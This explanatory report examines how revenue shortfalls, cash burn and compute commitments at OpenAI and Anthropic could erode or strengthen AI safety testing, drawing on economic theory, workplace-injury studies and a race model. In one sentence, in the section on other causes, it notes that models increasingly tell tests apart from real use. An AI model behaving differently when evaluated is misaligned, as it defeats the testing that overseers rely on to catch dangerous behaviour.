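# Financial pressure on AI developers and its effect on safety

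## What it means for an AI developer's revenue to lag

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, get most of their income from selling AI. Google DeepMind's parent company can also fund AI research from its advertising profits. All of them need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train, run and research AI models. A developer's revenue lags when the income from its models arrives later than the bills for developing them, or falls short of what the company has already promised to spend on the next ones. The company then covers the difference with money from investors and lenders.

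The shortfall matters for safety because safety work (testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards, studying why models misbehave) takes money and time. A company short of money may rush its products to market and test them less. Alternatively, its investors may lose patience and cut funding, leaving less money to make AI more capable. The first outcome would increase risk while the second could reduce it, and how likely each is depends on how the developer raises and spends money.

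### What a developer pays for, and when

Most of an AI developer's spending goes to compute, and most of that compute is used for research rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data and basic research. Answering users' questions (inference) cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic's more recent spending is split similarly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future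 models.

Developers also have to pay staff, partly in shares. At OpenAI, the shares alone came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures in The Wall Street Journal.

A developer pays for the experiments, the training run and the researchers before a model is released and starts to earn revenue. By then it has also started work on the next model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model in one year and earns $2 billion from it the next year, while spending $5 billion on its successor. The company has doubled its money on the first model but loses $3 billion in the second year. As long as each model costs several times as much as the last, a developer can make good products and keep reporting large losses for as long as lenders fund it.

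Data centres make the timing worse because they take a long time to build. Developers therefore reserve capacity years ahead through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a set amount of computing power over several years. They owe all or part of the contract price even if revenue is lower than expected. Anthropic, for example, has committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined $630 billion of the company's contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value.

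AI developers sign multi-year compute contracts partly because buying compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-notice compute in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. In the middle of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver and had agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing.

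Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that can pay for data centres from other profits. Five of them were on course to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of the year was $482 million. The company rents, so its exposure is in its spending commitments instead, but it now plans to buy some of its own chips.

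### Why a better model does not bring in money at once

A business has to change how it works before a more capable model is worth more to it, and businesses change slowly. The consultancy McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June for its annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who use AI in their own jobs, 80% said it made them more productive. But only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share whose organisations were scaling up AI across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. These answers are impressions, and managers may have no good way of telling how much of a year's profit came from AI, but the people who set next year's AI budget have to rely on much the same impressions. About one respondent in five said that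 the running costs of AI were already limiting its use, though most expected to invest more.

Many users of AI systems pay nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Every answer to a free user consumes compute, so gaining free users raises a developer's costs. Advertising recovers some of the money. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the roughly $10 billion the company takes in in a single quarter.

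Competition then forces developers to pass part of each improvement on to customers through lower prices. OpenAI cut prices to win business clients in 2026, 金融界 reports. At Anthropic, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A developer also cannot easily stop spending on research and keep earning from its current model. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI argued that because freely downloadable models are less than a year behind the best ones, a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to keep its advantage.

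Revenue can lag and still grow quickly by ordinary standards. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year before. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars, according to Tully's figures. A lag can close in half a year and then reopen. In the following quarter, expensive short-term compute helped push the company back into an operating loss.

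### Losses, cash and a real shortage

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its securities. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for each one it earned. (Even that figure leaves out the $2.6 billion of pay in shares.)

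Developers tend to quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a yearly figure. A company that sells $4 billion of services in October has a run-rate of $48 billion, even if its sales fall in November. In September 2026 the press put OpenAI's run-rate at $70 billion, and a month later the figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Someone had restated OpenAI's figure by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two. Landymore notes that some people read the change as an admission of weakness, but Mills's explanation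 is more convincing. Accounting rules allow both methods, so the companies' headline figures are not comparable without adjustment.

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends in a period than its business brings in. If a developer collects $10 billion from customers in a year and pays out $18 billion, it burns $8 billion. Runway is how long it can continue at that rate before it needs new money. With $24 billion in the bank, it has a runway of three years. Cash burn can differ widely from operating loss, because paying employees in shares counts as a cost but uses no cash, and a chip uses cash on the day of purchase but is recorded as a cost gradually over several years.

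The largest reported losses may involve hardly any cash. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. In the first half of the year, when most of this loss fell, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash.

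OpenAI's operating loss does not by itself show that OpenAI is short of money. A developer chooses to spend money on research for its next model, and investors who expect that research to pay off fund it willingly. They can even supply more than a company uses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

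A company has a real shortage when its cash, its likely revenue and whatever investors will still provide do not cover the bills it cannot cancel. By that test Anthropic was comfortable in the autumn of 2026, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due over the following year. Another $825 billion or so falls due later, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it can pay this only if revenue keeps growing fast. So whether a developer with long commitments has a shortage depends largely on a forecast, and the people running the company may feel pressed years before the money runs out. They may also feel pressed because investors have paid for growth that has yet to appear.

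### Two pathways from money to safety

Safety erosion is the pathway in which financial pressure leads a developer to test less, loosen its rules or release riskier products. It runs roughly like this:

1. Revenue falls short of the developer's commitments, or of what its investors expect.
2. Managers look for money they can get within months, from new products, new kinds of customer, earlier releases or lower costs.
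3. Safety work gets in the way. Testing delays a launch, safeguards turn away requests from paying customers, and safety researchers use compute that could earn money.
4. Managers shorten the tests, or weaken the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
5. Models reach the public with dangerous behaviour that longer testing would have caught.

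Most places don't require an outsider to approve step 4. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues describe most such measures as voluntary.

If this pathway were at work, testing periods would shrink, frameworks would lose requirements, and safety teams would lose people and compute. The timing of these cuts and which companies make them matter more as evidence than any single change. The cuts would come after bad financial news and go deeper at companies with a short runway than at Google. A developer might also accept sources of income it had earlier turned down. OpenAI put adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". This suggests that OpenAI is willing to give up a commercial scruple for revenue, but not necessarily that it would skip a test for dangerous capabilities.

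Other causes can produce the same signs. A rich company may hurry because it fears a rival. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had probably decided against training GPT-5 with more compute, which would have taken longer, because of strong market pressure, though that judgement concerned training rather than safety testing. Testing has also become technically harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer that has made no cuts may still miss a dangerous behaviour.

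Investment pullback is the pathway in which investors and lenders supply less money and AI capability grows more slowly:

1. Investors come to doubt that revenue will catch up with spending.
2. Share prices fall, lenders ask for higher interest, and developers raise less than they had planned.
3. Hyperscalers reduce their capital expenditure. Neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power and depend heavily on borrowing, have to cancel or postpone data centres.
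4. Developers get less compute than they had counted on, so they run fewer experiments and train smaller models.
5. Capability grows more slowly, and safety researchers and regulators have more time to prepare.

The Next Web argues that capital expenditure on the present scale makes sense only if the companies that buy cloud services eventually become more productive. McKinsey's unchanged 37% would worry an investor who agreed, which explains the doubt in step 1.

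If revenue lags, funding should weaken first, with smaller investment rounds and lower spending plans. Growth in developers' compute would slow later, because contracts that can't be cancelled and half-finished data centres would keep adding capacity after funding weakens. Outsiders can follow this roughly, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five top developers use. Capability gains would slow last. One measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If share prices fell but compute growth didn't later slow, the fall would show only that investors were nervous.

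Step 4 is less certain than it looks because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow for a few years by taking a larger share of it, so the compute used for the most capable models could keep rising even if the total stagnated. Epoch AI adds that growth beyond those few years would require an economic transformation, which suggests that a slowdown could come even without a panic.

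Both pathways can operate at once in different companies. One developer may lose its backers and shrink while another, which still has money but is preparing for a stock-market listing, hurries its releases. The pathways can also follow one another in a single company, in either order. Managers may cut testing to reach a revenue target, miss it anyway, and then lose their funding. Or a developer whose investors have already left may drop its safety research to keep its products running. In that last case, capability grows more slowly but each release is less safe than it would have been, so a fall in investment alone does not show whether the public is safer.

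## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, spend and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two frontier developers whose finances outsiders know best. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 before it listed on the stock market, and journalists have obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and several of its investor presentations. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns and depends on new money from investors. Anthropic nearly covers its costs, but it has signed contracts that only a much larger company could afford.

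### OpenAI's losses in 2025

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from the company's audited accounts, as reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same totals, citing the Financial Times.

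OpenAI's revenue was three and a half times that of 2024 and beat the company's own target. Providing the products cost $7.5 billion, which left $5.6 billion. Sales and marketing used up all of that, and administration cost another $1.6 billion. Research and development cost $19.2 billion, more than the company's entire revenue. Without research, OpenAI would have lost less than $2 billion, so almost all of the loss came from developing future models. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, about half of its total spending.

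Many headlines reported a much larger net loss of $38.5 billion. OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025. Investors held interests that could turn into shares, along with warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. These claims rose in value by $41.55 billion, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss although it paid nobody. That brought the total loss to $60.35 billion, after smaller items such as interest. OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of the loss to outside owners of parts of the group, leaving $38.5 billion for itself. Without the revaluation, the total would have been $18.8 billion, slightly less than the operating loss.

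### OpenAI at the end of 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. Some reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion of pay in shares. According to 金融界, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said sales to businesses doubled in the quarter and now bring in more than half of revenue.

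OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than OpenAI had forecast, so the earlier forecast must have been about $25 billion. The extra $20 billion came mostly from much faster spending in the second half of the year, and weak sales explain little of it. OpenAI told investors in July that it expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. By December it expected $35 billion.

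The forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. That would be an average of $8.75 billion a month, roughly double OpenAI's monthly revenue at the end of September.

OpenAI burns $45 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a month. It has been trying to raise $20 billion from investors, which would last a little over five months at that rate.

Most of OpenAI's runway comes from an earlier funding round, in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. It also had nearly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025. If investors have paid in all of the March money, OpenAI should finish 2026 with roughly $100 billion, enough for a little over two years at the present rate. The runway is probably shorter than that, because OpenAI expects to spend faster later in the decade. In July it expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, and its latest figures for 2026 and 2027 add up to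 only $85 billion. If the five-year total still holds, OpenAI would burn an average of $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, and the cash would run out around the end of 2028. OpenAI itself reportedly expected the March money to last until 2028 at the earliest.

OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion, which is a bad sign even though it does not need the money to get through the winter. In September it asked for $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. By early December it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time, but it still had not closed the round. Investors complained about the cash burn and about how little they could see of its accounts. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients wanted to take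 part. Borrowing is also expensive, because no major agency has given OpenAI a credit rating.

A stock-market listing could raise far more. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June and was expected to list in the autumn, but it pushed the date back, citing public concern about the risks of fast AI development. Some investors attributed the delay to doubt about whether the market would fairly value a company that keeps losing money, though those losses are also why OpenAI needs to list.

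### How the run-rate figures misled investors

Part of the investors' distrust dates from October, when OpenAI's reported run-rate fell from $70 billion to $50 billion. Investors treat run-rate as the clearest sign of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI companies' shares fell when the lower figure came out.

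The higher figure counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, as Mills explained, so OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales. But the figure circulated without that explanation. OpenAI expects sales of $35 billion for the whole of 2026, so anyone who took the higher figure for a year's sales would have thought the company was twice its real size.

Counting partners' sales in full doesn't change the loss, because it adds the same amount to revenue and to costs. Scaling up OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion would give about $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion, but OpenAI would still have lost $10.9 billion. Cash burn is therefore a better guide than run-rate to whether a developer can pay its bills.

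### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion, and its operations brought in cash for the first time. Yet the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public.)

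Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes. Suppose a lender buys $10 billion of notes from a company and can exchange them for a fixed number of shares, which then become five times as valuable. The notes are worth $50 billion, so the company records a $40 billion loss, although it has received $10 billion and paid out nothing. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted for practical purposes.

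Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo reports that the company blamed this on the $5 billion of short-notice compute and on $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. Those charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The slowdown in Anthropic's growth is a bigger concern. Revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters, but by 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker quarter largely to models that users disliked and to a strong rival model from OpenAI. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but the slowdown suggests that one unpopular generation of models can noticeably reduce Anthropic's sales growth.

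Those sales also depend on a few other companies. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. That is roughly $2 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, so enforcing the rules costs the company substantial revenue.

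### How much the November share sale raised

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. Reports of how much it raised vary from $68 billion to $118 billion because they count different things:

- Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the total in Manasvi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share*.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders owned 23.6 million of the shares on offer, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, so about $2 billion went to them. The company's own part was about $79.4 billion, the figure that Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives.
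- Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. That makes about $105 billion for Anthropic, which explains reports of "more than $100 billion".
- The banks running the sale had an option to sell extra shares, which could take the total to $118 billion.

The $68 billion was an early minimum, from before it was widely known that Anthropic had enlarged the sale. The best single figure for the sale is $105 billion, before the banks' fees. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit, so it can now draw on roughly $250 billion. The new shareholders get little control, because the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

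### What the two companies have promised to buy

Reports put OpenAI's compute commitments at $600 billion, $750 billion or $856 billion. All three figures are forecasts of its spending up to 2030, not totals of signed contracts. OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure in February, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In July, Rochefort (2026), in *OpenAI flambe*, reported that the company had raised its budget by a quarter, to $750 billion. The $856 billion figure comes from OpenAI's July presentation. It is unclear why the two July figures differ, but the presentation is the better source because it is a company document that also forecasts revenue and cash flow. OpenAI expected revenue of about $840 billion over the same five years, so compute alone would take all of it.

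Anthropic's first prospectus left the total of its spending commitments blank. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, and a week later Anthropic gave the figure as $895.4 billion. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone had grown by $6.8 billion in that week. Anthropic's total consists of signed contracts and leases, which Rijo says cover about two decades. OpenAI forecasts spending a similar amount in a quarter of that time, and can presumably drop whatever it has not yet signed.

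Some of Anthropic's contracts also commit it to less than their headline values. It rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion. Its contract with Amazon, for more than $100 billion over ten years, is a much longer obligation.

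Fixed commitments make a revenue shortfall more dangerous than the present loss suggests. OpenAI forecasts $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion of cash burn for 2027, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue were 20% lower, at $84 billion, and OpenAI still had to spend the full $145 billion, it would burn $61 billion, about 50% more than forecast. If it could cut its spending by 20% too, it would burn about $32 billion. In practice the figure would fall between the two, since some costs shrink when customers use the models less.

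An operating loss also leaves out most of what a company has promised to spend, because it covers only the compute used in that period. A revenue shortfall would come just as the company needed to raise more money from investors who had expected growth. Suppliers might agree to renegotiate, because Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business all rely on OpenAI's contracts for much of their expected revenue and would not gain from bankrupting it.

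### Which company is short of money

OpenAI's income does not currently cover its bills. It can probably keep paying them into 2028 with money that investors have already given it, but they have become reluctant to give more. Anthropic has no comparable shortfall. Its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, and its reserves are more than three times the $70 billion of commitments due within a year.

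But both companies' plans depend on growth. The table shows roughly what each would face if its revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A year's revenue without growth | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Payments in the coming year | $145 billion, all planned spending | $70 billion, compute and infrastructure commitments only |
| Reserves | about $100 billion | about $250 billion |

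OpenAI would burn $105 billion in a year and use up its reserves unless it cut spending. How far it could cut depends on how much of its planned compute it has already contracted to buy, which outsiders do not know.

Anthropic would have longer before it ran short of money. Its revenue would cover almost all of the first year's commitments, but not salaries and other costs, and its reserves could make up the difference. The difficulty would be the $825 billion due after that. Spread evenly over two decades, it would cost about $43 billion a year, which the company could pay. But several of the largest known contracts end within ten years. If the whole sum fell due over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, $24 billion more than its revenue. It would then have a real shortage too, but would know about it several years ahead.

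## Why a company short of money might spend less on safety, or more

Safety work is an investment that a developer pays for today to make a disaster less likely later. A company short of money cuts many kinds of investment, and it has particular reasons to cut safety. But a disaster could also destroy a company that is already weak, which gives it a reason to be careful. Economists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly in ordinary companies, and more recently some researchers have built models of AI developers.

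### Limited liability

A company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested in it. If a company worth $100 million causes $1 billion of harm, its victims may end up with the whole company, but they can't normally make the shareholders pay the other $900 million. Shareholders who care only about money would therefore treat the accident as a $100 million loss and spend too little on preventing it.

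Debt makes this worse, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976. Suppose a company owes its lenders $90 million. A cautious plan would leave it with $100 million, of which the shareholders would keep $10 million. A risky plan would leave it with either $150 million or $30 million, with equal chances. The risky plan is worse for the company on average, at $90 million. But the shareholders would get $60 million if it worked and nothing if it failed, an average of $30 million. They gain from choosing the worse plan because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

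OpenAI and Anthropic have raised a great deal of money by selling shares, and they never have to repay it. But their compute commitments work much like debt, because the bills come due whether or not revenue comes in. If either company went bankrupt, its cloud suppliers would bear part of the loss.

### Costs now, benefits later

Companies that need cash quickly tend to cut spending whose benefits are slow and hard to see, and Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) argue in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that safety spending is of this kind. A safer factory has less downtime and fewer lawsuits, and its owner can pay slightly lower wages because workers face less danger, but these savings build up over years. Serious accidents are rare, so managers struggle to show investors what a safety budget has achieved, and most companies don't track what they spend on safety.

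Some of the cost of safety comes from slower work. The aluminium producer Alcoa set a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklift trucks on one production floor, which needs no new equipment but slows the work. Longer testing similarly slows the development of an AI model.

A company short of money values later savings less. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million now and will save $1.5 million in three years. For a company that can borrow at 10% a year, that saving is worth about $1.13 million today, so it should buy the safeguard. If a company short of money has to pay 20%, the saving is worth only about $870,000 to it, which is less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard is worth even less if the company may not exist in three years.

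### Reputation

A company that expects to stay in business for a long time protects its reputation, because one bad product can cost it years of sales. Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman argued in 1991 that this incentive weakens as bankruptcy approaches. Cutting quality saves cash immediately, but customers take time to notice. The owners benefit if the savings keep the company alive, and they lose little from the damage to its reputation if it fails anyway.

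Financial pressure can also improve safety. Jensen argued in 1986 that debt disciplines managers, because a company with interest to pay can't afford waste. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that a more efficient company might have fewer accidents. A developer that is about to ask investors for money also has a reason to avoid a scandal, though this mostly encourages it to prevent problems that would become known before the investors pay, and does less to encourage it to prevent problems that would appear a year later.

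### Whether to delay a release

Suppose a company worth 100 is about to release an AI model. Delaying the release for more testing would cut the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. The disaster would cost society 1,000 and destroy the company.

The delay is worth 20 to society (2% of 1,000) but only 2 to the company (2% of 100). If the delay costs 1 in lost sales, a financially secure company runs the tests. If the company needs to raise money soon, however, the delay might also add three percentage points to the risk that it fails to do so and collapses. That risk costs the company another 3, for a total of 4, so it releases the model without the extra tests, even though the delay would have been worth 20 to society.

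In general, a company that considers only its own value will test if

d × L > c + f × V

where d is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, L is what the company would lose in a disaster, c is the cost of the delay in lost sales, f is the extra risk of failing to raise money, and V is the company's value. Limited liability means that L can't be larger than V.

If a disaster would destroy the company, L equals V, and the condition becomes d > f + c/V. In the example, the company stops testing once the funding risk exceeds one percentage point. Being more valuable hardly helps, since a company worth 1,000 would gain 20 from the delay but lose 30 from the same three-point funding risk.

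The funding term can also be negative. Suppose a weak company is worth only 40. Testing is then worth 0.8 to it and costs 1, so it doesn't test. But if testing properly made investors more willing to fund the company, and so cut the risk of a failed fundraising by one point, the net cost of testing would fall to 0.6 and the company would test. The need for money can lead a company to test in this way only if investors can tell whether it has tested well, and care.

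The largest developers have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's November share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so a test that cut the chance of ruin by two percentage points would be worth about $30 billion to its shareholders, more than the company's third-quarter revenue. On these figures, Anthropic should accept a long delay to run the test. However, a disaster might cost the company much less than its full value, for example if nobody could trace the harm to its model. The valuation also depends on fast growth, and a long delay could make investors doubt that growth.

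### Evidence from injuries and product recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether companies short of money have more workplace injuries. They matched US government injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. They compared each workplace that appeared more than once with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between workplaces, such as dangerous machinery, would not distort the result.

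The injury rate was 5.6% higher in the year after a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, which was about 22% of the value of its assets. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher. Debt predicted injuries over the following two years, but injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of the injuries probably was not causing the borrowing. However, a company's cash holdings did not predict injuries in these comparisons, which counts against the theory. Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat the debt result as strong evidence of a causal link.

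They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits, by the equivalent of 8.7% for a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped refinancing many loans. Injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt falling due, by the equivalent of 11.9% for a fall in cash flow of the same size.
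- Oil prices rose and fell sharply during the 2000s. When they rose, injuries fell at the factories and other non-oil workplaces that oil companies owned, by the equivalent of 8.4%.

All three tests have weaknesses. Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event gave companies or took from them, so the percentages are rough. In the 2008 test, the companies with debt falling due were in different industries from the others, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. But each event affected different companies, and unrelated flaws are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the direction the theory predicts. The tests are fairly good evidence that a lack of money makes workplaces more dangerous, and weaker evidence about how much.

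An earlier study of US companies by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that those with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations rather than injuries. A company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. An AI developer could do the same by running every test its safety framework requires but spending less time on each.

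Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. Loans often come with conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks a loan condition, and attributes the decline to the lenders' demands for lower costs.

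Financial pressure affects customers as well as workers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) studied product recalls, in which a company takes back goods because of a safety problem. Companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To check that debt was not just a sign of bad management, Kini and colleagues also examined two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. They found the same pattern. Faulty products are closer than injuries to workers to the harm an AI developer might cause, though a recall also requires someone to discover the fault and act on it.

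More money does not always make a company safer, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices went up. A mine earns more from each hour of digging when prices are high, so it gives up more money for each hour it spends on safety. Events that gave mines more cash without making production more profitable reduced injuries.

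AI developers face the same conflict when demand is high, because the chips that safety researchers use could serve customers instead. A developer might therefore cut safety work during a boom as well as when money is short, and a cut during a boom would not support the theory of safety erosion.

Workplace injuries also differ from AI disasters in who pays for them. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, much of it probably because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. So companies short of money cut safety even when they bear much of the cost of injuries. An AI developer doesn't pay wages to the strangers its model might harm, so it would have less reason than a factory owner to prevent the harm unless courts or regulators made it pay.

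### Racing to be first

Competition can make a developer cut safety even if it has plenty of money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

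A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain and the loss are equal:

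s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

This model leaves out revenue and the risk of running out of cash, but a shortage of money could change e. If a developer would go bankrupt when a rival won, its shareholders would be left with nothing after either a rival's win or a disaster, so for them e is 1. Google has other profits and would survive losing the race, so its e should be lower. This is another effect of limited liability, and it suggests that a developer whose survival depends on winning will accept more danger.

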